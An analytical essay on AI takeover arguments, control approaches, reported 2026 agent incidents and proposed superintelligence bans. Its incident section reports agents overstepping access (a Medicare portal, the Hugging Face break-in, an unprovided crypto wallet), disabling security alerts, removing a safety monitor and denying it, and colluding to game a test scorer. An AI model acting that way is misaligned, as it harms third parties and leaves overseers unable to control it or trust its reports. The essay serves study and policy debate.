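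Critics reply that this reason to seek power is often very weak. An agent that books a flight gains almost nothing from controlling a power station, and most tasks people give AI have a natural end. Shapira and Craig Kaplan discussed whether peaceful "stoner" AIs, which want little, could survive alongside a "Caesar" AI that wants to conquer everything. If they could not, a single ambitious system might be enough to cause a disaster. Companies also have good commercial reasons to build agents with long-term, open-ended aims, such as making a business as profitable as possible. Still, instrumental convergence gives an AI only a reason to seek power, which might be outweighed if the AI also cared about obeying the law or respecting people's wishes.

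### What training produces

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them desires, such as those for sugar and sex, and not the goal of leaving descendants. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy those desires without serving their evolutionary purpose.

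An obvious weakness of the analogy is that developers can choose the training examples, study the results and train the model again, whereas nothing in evolution checked and corrected the results. Today's models also understand instructions well and usually follow them, so a superintelligence would be very unlikely to make paperclips because it had misunderstood a request.

However, developers can correct only the faults they notice. Christiano and Wiblin warn that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Developers can safely test an AI only where it has no real opportunity to seize power, so they have to infer how it would behave if it had one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, focuses on the version of the alignment problem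 he thinks has the highest stakes, and is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that researchers can solve it.

The premise that training is unreliable is well supported, as the incidents of 2026 confirm. Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that training would almost certainly fail, and fail badly enough to be fatal. The example of evolution cannot establish this, because it is a single case and most people still love their children, which is roughly what natural selection favoured. Paul Christiano takes a position in between. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports his view that better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

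### Who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares think one can confidently predict that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence without knowing exactly how. They compare this to a beginner playing the best chess engine, who cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win.

But chess players start with equal pieces, and with a large enough head start even a beginner can beat a grandmaster. Humanity would start with the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. However intelligent it was, an AI would also need time for physical experiments and could not foresee every accident that might ruin a plan. Today's systems would certainly lose a conflict with humanity. Business Today reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that these systems had moved closer to the abilities needed for a loss of control, but were still far from having them.

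The usual reply is that people will give away much of their head start. Christiano expects there could soon be billions of AI agents that are much faster than the best humans and better at almost everything. If companies, governments and armies came to depend on those agents, an AI would not need to defeat them from outside. It could also behave well until it was strong enough to win.

This last possibility makes the argument harder to refute, which is partly a weakness. If we should expect good behaviour from both a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one, then good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. It is still some evidence, because an AI that had to hide its aims in millions of conversations would probably slip sometimes. Researchers can also look for signs of those aims inside the model.

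Even if AI decisively defeated humanity, people might not go extinct. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, because an AI indifferent to people would eventually use the land, energy and materials they need to live. But an AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them enough, since they would need only a tiny share of what a superintelligence could obtain.

### Control as ordinary engineering

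Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety does not depend on giving AI the right goals, because even a capable AI has only the power that people grant it, and people can limit that power. Similarly, a bank does not need to be sure that every clerk is honest, because it can require a second signature on large payments and have auditors check the accounts.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. Audits would check a system before release and periodically afterwards, and monitoring would alert people when it departed from expected behaviour. They write that keeping control would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

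The incidents of 2026 have made Narayanan and Kapoor somewhat more cautious. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology) says that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem", although known methods would have prevented the most serious breach. They now call for more research on control, better tools, and changes within AI companies to make sure staff use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if there is enough investment.

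The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human level, and in its own scenario even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it doubts that control can stay useful as AI advances. An intelligence agency with excellent locks and passwords still has to worry that its employees are spies, because a capable insider can get around almost any precaution. The project argues that if the insider were a superintelligence, the only dependable protection would be that it did not want to harm anyone.

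The two sides disagree about control largely because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. They are also partly describing different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of control covers a world of advanced AI but not of superintelligence, which they consider an incoherent idea. On what comes after that world, they say, "We do not know." They think there will be time to find out, because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in ability. If AI research accelerates as the AI Futures Project expects, there may not be enough time.

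### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly entered computer systems without permission. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results. OpenAI has disclosed more than any other company. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, and it had typically taken months to discover them, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports. These are five of OpenAI's cases:

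| Date in 2026 | The agents' task | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Research on spending on medicines | Reached non-public files behind an Australian Medicare statistics portal |
| June | A test that required a payment | Paid with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not provided |
| July | Very hard cybersecurity problems, to solve alone and offline | Worked together and broke into another company, Hugging Face |
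| 3 October | Repairing a testing system | Switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team |
| 6 October | Copying a program | Removed a safety monitor, then denied it |

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents bypassed the controls isolating them, shared discoveries with one another and took "dangerous actions that no human directed". About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that most joined to learn how to trick the test's automatic scorer, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

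The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most agents already had answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had found those answers. Some agents refused to take part, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical".

The Medicare breach did less damage. The portal held aggregate statistics, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). His government was angrier about the delay in being told. OpenAI notified it only on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Marles compared the portal to a field behind a low fence, and said the agent had climbed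 the fence although "it wasn't asked to".

The October cases also had minor effects, but they are especially relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's view because the agents interfered with monitoring. In the first, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app took this as permission to switch off the security alerts as well. OpenAI has also seen several cases of agents launching software with the monitoring turned off.

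Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged similar break-ins during security tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* points out that those three companies traced their incidents to misconfigured tests that left the models connected to the internet, while OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions.

### Two ways to read them

Some researchers see the incidents as early signs of the behaviour that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, gives her personal view in Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. To her, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. She fears a takeover in which agents secretly establish themselves inside an AI company, recruit its newer models and gradually gain control of its work.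 Christiano also thinks the attack followed much of the course an attempted takeover would.

Others blame poor security and software that went too far in carrying out its tasks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia suggested that the solution is probably "as simple as engineering", according to Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition.

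Poor security explains much of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards used in its public products to the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got in. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in such tests when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

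Over-persistence explains much of the rest. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. The agents had no good way to give up, so they kept trying more extreme methods.

But weak security explains only how the agents broke out, not why they did it. In several cases, the agents' written reasoning shows that they considered whether they had permission before going ahead. The one that spent the cryptocurrency questioned whether it was allowed to, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The Dossier blames badly secured tests for every publicly examined breakout, but that cannot explain the October cases, in which agents weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026),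 OpenAI suggests that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admits that it has no satisfying explanation.

The more alarming reading explains why agents went around barriers, tampered with records and helped one another without being told to. It also fits OpenAI's finding that some forms of cheating had earned rewards during the agents' training and become more common. Yoshua Bengio made the same point in a September essay, according to Forlini. But this reading leaves other facts unexplained. Agents seriously seeking power would have had more reason to deceive the people who could stop them, and less reason to spend days on an attack that could not raise their scores. Christiano himself notes that they did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over.

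The two readings are compatible, and OpenAI accepts parts of both. The incidents are good evidence for the third premise, because OpenAI did not intend to train agents that would break into other companies. They are also modest evidence for the second, since agents with a narrow goal sought access and computing power to help them reach it. They provide almost no evidence that AI systems have lasting aims of their own, which a deliberate takeover would probably require.

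The number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many times agents have run. If one run in 100,000 went badly wrong, a company that ran its agents a million times would have about ten incidents. That would be a very low rate for a chatbot but a worrying one for agents with access to hospitals or power grids. How soon people find out also matters. In all the cases described in *OpenAI’s systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* (Conger, Swanson and Kang), the developers learned what their agents had done only afterwards.

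OpenAI is now testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for excuses to do so. It would help to compare how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove other parts of a program that seem equally unnecessary to the task. Similar rates would suggest carelessness. If agents removed monitors much more often, Huang's explanation would be hard to defend.

### Estimates of extinction risk

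Several prominent researchers have put numbers on the danger, but they have not all estimated the same thing:

| Source | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Misaligned AI causes human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% | AI takes over, if people build it as fast and as easily as they can |
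| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | 5% (median) | AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power |

Business Today reports the first two. Christiano's figure is conditional on developers taking little care. He hopes they will do better but still considers the risk exceptionally high. Others consider the risk too small to be worth estimating. In Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and puts it in the same class as an alien invasion.

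Each of these figures is somebody's judgement of arguments like the four premises above, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to measure the risk.

The AI Impacts survey shows how unstable such judgements are. One group of researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet mentioning a cause seems to have doubled the median estimate.

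Breaking the question into steps makes the reasoning easier to check but not much more certain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six steps, from the feasibility of building powerful agents by 2070 to a permanent catastrophe, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five estimates would raise the result from 5% to 12%, and few people could confidently say that 40% was a better estimate than 50% for any of them. Carlsmith soon raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Whether or not numbers this uncertain should guide policy, they show where people disagree. Someone who accepts the first three premises but thinks humanity would probably win a conflict should give a much lower figure than Yudkowsky and Soares, who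 treat defeat as almost certain.

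## What a superintelligence ban would prohibit

News reports use the word "ban" for several policies. A permanent ban would prohibit superintelligence with no provision for lifting the ban. A conditional ban would last until stated conditions were met. A pause would stop some current work for a limited period, usually to let regulators or researchers catch up. A compute cap would forbid training runs above a certain size, whatever the model was for.

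In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks only for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The pause would have stopped work as soon as it began but, as thezvi points out, critics who think superintelligence is far away should expect the ban to have little effect on AI development for the next few years.

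### The proposals and their status

The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". It had 32,214 signatures soon after publication, and RUSI counts over 800 prominent signatories. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Stuart Russell, who also signed, says in Hardin that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. If no developer can yet meet that demand, however, the proposal would in practice ban development until one can.

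Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposed the Statement. He argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone would take some form of global coordination, which he thought could be worse than the problem. He said he would have kept quiet if the text had said never to build superintelligence. The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue under that rule. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, although he does not expect even AGI soon. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a reasonable defence of a public appeal, but a court would need those definitions to convict anyone.

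On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the UK Parliament, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual legislator proposed it without the government, and such bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). The government will not support it but is considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 parliamentarians have asked the prime minister to adopt the bill, according to Miotti (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

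In the United States, Sanders announced his legislation on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both were still in committee in November and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

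The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by not staffing the department. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems. Read literally, that would stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the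 sponsors for taking the subject seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary".

ControlAI has also shared a draft US bill with congressional offices of both parties. Miotti says it would prohibit superintelligent AI while allowing other AI development for defence and competitiveness, which would make it narrower than the Sanders–Casar bill.

The most detailed proposal is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers and that the treaty is an illustration whose numbers are only their best guesses.

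| Proposal | What it would forbid anyone to develop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Public appeal with no legal force |
| ControlAI's draft of the UK bill | AI that can seriously damage UK security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Sobel's bill is before Parliament without government support |
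| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or could destroy or disempower humanity | In committee in both chambers |
| Draft treaty | AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" | Illustration, not under negotiation |

### What the definitions would catch

Small changes in these definitions could determine whether today's products are legal. In their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The leading models arguably meet that definition already. The bill's new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the bill might have required companies to delete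 their best products.

Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that by 23 September the wording had changed to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. This is a much higher standard, but it doesn't specify which humans the AI has to exceed. Models already on sale exceed a typical adult's knowledge of law, medicine and chemistry, but none outperforms the best specialist in most fields. The Statement's "all humans" avoids this ambiguity, but the Future of Life Institute's press release describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the note accompanying the Statement uses "essentially all".

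ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by whether a system can get the better of the state, without mentioning intelligence. Sobel's argument in PoliticsHome helps explain this choice, since he describes a superintelligence as a threat in its own right, not a weapon that a country could possess. But the draft does not require the system to act on its own. An earlier amendment of Sobel's did, by defining superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", among other things, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

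Without that requirement, the definition might cover a very good hacking tool. If Anthropic's Mythos really broke into classified US systems, a model that could do the same to British intelligence might qualify as a superintelligence under the draft, even if it was poor at everything else. Supporters might be happy to prohibit such a model, but most people wouldn't call it a superintelligence.

### What should trigger the prohibition

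A law has to use criteria that an inspector or a court can verify. The obvious criterion is a model's abilities, because they are what would make a superintelligence dangerous, but a developer can measure them only after training the model, when the prohibited system already exists. Some abilities in these definitions, such as being able to destroy humanity, would be impossible to measure even then because nobody could safely run the test.

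Both bills therefore cover warning signs as well. ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring money and other resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

Sanders and Casar's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. An AI counts as having one of these abilities only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Deception is a poor criterion, since any chatbot can write a convincing lie. Unless the final rules set a threshold for deception, they could prohibit nearly every language model.

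Compute is easier to use because a developer knows roughly how much it will need before training begins. But it is a poor proxy for ability, because methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^23 in three years. The head of the new American department would adjust the threshold every year, but there is no formula for the right number. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Congress Docket. A training threshold also does not account for improvements from giving a finished model more time to reason. ControlAI's draft would require large suppliers of AI chips to record who uses them, but it sets no cap.

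A law could instead prohibit the attempt to build superintelligence. Several companies say that this is their goal, so prosecutors would have some easy cases until the companies began describing their goal differently. ControlAI's draft deals with this by punishing recklessness as well as intent. It presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work is connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill. The draft treaty goes further and assumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This stops developers from avoiding the ban by hiding their aim, but the assumption also applies to developers whose aims are harmless.

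Restrictions on certain kinds of research would apply earliest, before anyone had trained a dangerous model, but the same methods produce both dangerous and harmless systems. The treaty's list of methods used to create frontier models includes architectures, data curation and training algorithms, which together cover much of what machine-learning researchers study. The restrictions could be fairly modest or could close most of the field, depending on which research a new international agency chose to restrict.

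### A model built to automate AI research

The Statement does not settle whether a laboratory could legally train a model to do AI research by itself, because the model might be useless at everything else. thezvi interprets the Statement as opposing any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, but people who disagree about recursive self-improvement would disagree about whether training this model qualifies. Sanders and Casar clearly want to stop such training. Common Dreams reports that Casar told journalists the bill targets recursive self-improvement.

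ControlAI's draft makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, even if the attempt fails, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But the offence covers only AI that acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it shapes the goals or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. A laboratory might therefore avoid the offence by having an employee approve every stage.

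An employee's approval might protect the laboratory even if the employee never read the AI's plans, though prosecutors could still try to prove recklessness. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but not for automated research. ControlAI could easily close this gap by applying the rule to both.

### A very large medical model

Now suppose that a hospital group trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of scans, patient records and protein sequences. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this takes

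6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The model can only do medicine, so it is not a superintelligence under the Statement, and the Statement's organisers want more such tools. Casar says he is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", but his bill's pause would stop the project because training the model would take more than 10^25 operations. If the same model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would need only 9 × 10^24 operations and could go ahead, although its risks would be about the same.

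The size of a model would not matter under ControlAI's draft. An AI that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons, and the draft does not accept good intentions as a defence to deliberately developing a superintelligence or facilitating its development. A hospital group would probably be legally safe with a model that only answered scientists' questions, since the model could not design medicines or poisons on its own. The group would face much more legal risk with an agent that designed molecules and ordered the ingredients itself.

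The draft treaty would allow large projects only under international supervision. If a hospital group built a model that exceeded the treaty's limits without obtaining permission, the treaty would presume that the group was trying to build a superintelligence. That presumption would be absurd for a hospital group, but it would spare inspectors from judging every developer's account of what its model was for.

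### A method that makes training ten times cheaper

Suppose a researcher publishes a way to train any model with a tenth of the compute. The Sanders–Casar ban would not cover the paper, because the ban applies to AI systems. But a model that used to take 10^25 operations to train would now take 10^24, so developers could train it without being subject to the pause until the department lowered the threshold.

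The British minister in charge could add such methods to ControlAI's list of prohibited "accelerants", but automated AI research is the only one the draft requires the list to include. A prosecutor might still argue that the researcher had recklessly helped others to develop superintelligence. A jury would find this difficult to decide, since the researcher could not know who would use the method or for what. The researcher could also avoid British law by doing all the work abroad.

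The method would cause the most trouble for the treaty. The treaty would allow people to own up to 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, or chips with the same total speed, without monitoring. Its drafters chose this limit to make illegally large training runs on unmonitored chips too slow to be practical. Together, 16 H100s can do at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a training run of 10^25 operations would take them 20 years. With the new method, they could produce an equally good model in two years.

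The head of the treaty's agency could lower the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the agency's executive council approved it. Several discoveries of better methods could force the limit down to the level of an ordinary office computer. A permanent cap on compute would probably not stay effective for long if researchers remained free to publish such methods. This is a strong argument for the treaty's restrictions on research, which otherwise look like its most extreme provision.

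### What would count as scientific consensus

The Statement requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done safely", not just that it could be. They would have to believe that a safe method exists and also trust the developers to follow it.

The Statement does not define broad consensus or specify whose opinion counts. Many of the people who know the systems best work at AI companies, which gives them a financial interest in lifting the ban. One possible rule is to lift the ban only if nine in ten AI researchers put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster below 1%. That rule would clearly keep the ban in place today, since the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey was 5%. But the answers to that survey depended heavily on how the question was worded, so whoever wrote the questions could greatly influence the result.

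Ball's objection also applies here. Scientists may need to study systems close to superintelligence before they can agree on how to control one, and a strict ban could prevent them from building those systems. The Statement prohibits only superintelligence itself, but nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, so a cautious regulator would stop scientists well short of it. thezvi doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a sufficiently low risk instead.

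Anthony Aguirre's replacement wording for the Sanders–Casar bill would leave the decision to an independent authority, so no one would have to measure consensus. That is more workable, but a company would then need to persuade only one body, and a government that wanted to win a race could appoint people who were easy to persuade.

### What would count as public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with the Statement, and the level of support varied with the question. According to the press release, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation of AI. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the release describes as "unregulated development".

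Tegmark's conclusion that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" does not follow, because the 95% includes everyone who did not support the status quo. That group would include people who wanted light regulation and rapid progress, and might include people with no opinion. The 64% is much better evidence of support for a conditional ban, but even that may overstate it, because few people will say they want anything developed before it is safe. Support would probably be lower if the question mentioned delayed medical treatments or the possibility that China would go ahead.

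The poll also did not test the Statement's requirement for public support. That requirement matters only once scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, because the ban stays in place until then. A relevant question would be, "If scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely, should companies be allowed to develop it?" Some people who wanted to wait for scientific agreement would answer yes, while others might still say no because they feared losing their jobs or did not want a few companies to have so much power. The public could then keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety.

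Even a clear answer would not settle how much support is enough or who has to give it. Americans could strongly favour superintelligence while Indians or Brazilians strongly opposed it, and the result would affect people in all these countries.

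## Whether doubt about timelines defeats the case for a ban

Many people who doubt that superintelligence is near conclude that nobody needs to ban it. The law professor Paul Ohm gives a clear version of this reasoning in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Summarising Narayanan and Kapoor with approval in June 2026, he writes that laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature, because they would "aim for the wrong targets and solve the wrong problems". Written out in full, the argument is:

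1. Superintelligence is not near.
2. A ban on a technology is worth having only when the technology is near.
3. A ban on superintelligence is therefore unnecessary or premature.

Sceptics usually defend the first premise at length and leave the second unstated. Forecasters disagree about whether the first is true, but even if it is, the conclusion does not follow without the second.

### Preparing for a distant danger

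As a general rule, the second premise is false. The AI Futures Project points out that people often wish earlier generations had acted sooner. Doctors who prescribed antibiotics carelessly decades ago helped produce bacteria that almost no drug can kill. The project argues that if superintelligence is 50 years away, it will be a problem for today's children. It accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, which reduces the value of early action but does not eliminate it.

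Bans also take time to arrange. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before opening it for signature in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. If a treaty on superintelligence took 15 years, a government that expected superintelligence in 2045 would have to start negotiating by 2030, or earlier if it was unsure of the date.

The objection that a ban is premature is harder to answer than the objection that it is unnecessary. If legislators had tried to outlaw superintelligence in 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, they might well have restricted chess-style search programs and ignored neural networks, which were then out of fashion but now underlie every leading system. Today's compute thresholds could be just as outdated in 20 years. But this is more a problem with detailed technical criteria than with prohibition itself. A 1997 law against building a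 machine that outperforms everyone at everything would not have needed amending since, although inspectors would have struggled to apply it.

### Bans made in advance

Governments have several times prohibited things that nobody had yet done, or that few had tried.

| Ban | What it forbids | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space | Missiles that only pass through space |
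| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone | Lasers that blind by accident or target optical equipment, and the development of the banned weapons |
| Council of Europe protocol on cloning, 1998 | Trying to create a human being genetically identical to another | Countries that have not joined, and most cloning of cells for research |

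All three bans have largely held. As far as anyone knows, no state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit, no army has made blinding lasers a regular weapon, and nobody has cloned a person. But states have tested the limits. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union developed a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and the United States chose not to call it a violation. In 2024 the US government accused Russia of developing an orbital nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied.

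The United Nations also tried to ban human cloning worldwide, and failed. Almost every government wanted to outlaw cloning babies, but dozens, including the United States, insisted on also outlawing the cloning of embryos for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration. Campaigners against superintelligence could make the same mistake if they insist on a bill as broad as Sanders and Casar's when a narrower one might pass.

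None of the three technologies was distant when it was banned. By 1967 both superpowers had nuclear weapons and satellites, prototype blinding lasers existed by 1995, and the cloning protocol followed the birth of Dolly the sheep. For someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, the 1977 convention against hostile modification of the environment is a closer precedent. The governments that negotiated it listed earthquakes and tsunamis as examples of what it covered, though no army could cause a tsunami on demand then, and none can now. That part of the ban has imposed almost no burden, but there has also been very little for it to prevent.

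Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, cites past agreements on contentious issues as a reason for hope, and argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems. That is true, but AI differs from these precedents in ways that make a ban harder. States gave up little when they banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, because missiles on the ground could already reach their targets, and few people wanted to clone a child. Companies and governments strongly want superintelligence. The earlier bans also cover recognisable physical acts, such as launching a warhead into orbit or implanting an embryo. An AI developer might breach a ban while improving a legal and useful product, and not realise it until later.

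The consequences of a violation differ too. Governments could still enforce a cloning ban after one cloned child was born, but one uncontrolled superintelligence might stop them from enforcing a ban on building another. That possibility makes a ban harder to rely on, but it also makes it riskier to wait until the technology exists before prohibiting it.

### Whether risk estimates can guide policy

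If a distant danger can justify a ban, the size of the danger matters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024) that nobody can estimate it well enough to guide a government. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with records of past cases, as insurers do for accidents; with a physical model, as astronomers partly do for asteroids; or with the forecaster's own judgement. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no such model, so forecasters have only their judgement to rely on.

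Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The estimate of an AI expert at the 75th percentile was at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th.

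A government could not rely on a good track record to decide which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet a judge using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts from each to tell confidently which was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who already think AI is extraordinarily powerful are more likely to join the field.

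They conclude that a government should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that it should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely.

This is a convincing argument against treating a figure such as 10% as a measurement, but a less convincing one against a ban. As the first reader to comment on the essay noticed, if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is low, but thought they should also do so if it is high.

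The AI Futures Project objects that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were certain of safety. It recalls an article by the economist Tyler Cowen from early March 2020, when some people were extrapolating the growth of Covid cases and expected a pandemic, while others trusted the base rate, meaning how rarely such disasters happen. Those who waited for proof were in effect betting that the virus would not spread. One example chosen with hindsight proves little, and the project itself mentions the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But the example illustrates how a decision to wait can depend on an unstated estimate. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar point, that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain, although delay has its own risks.

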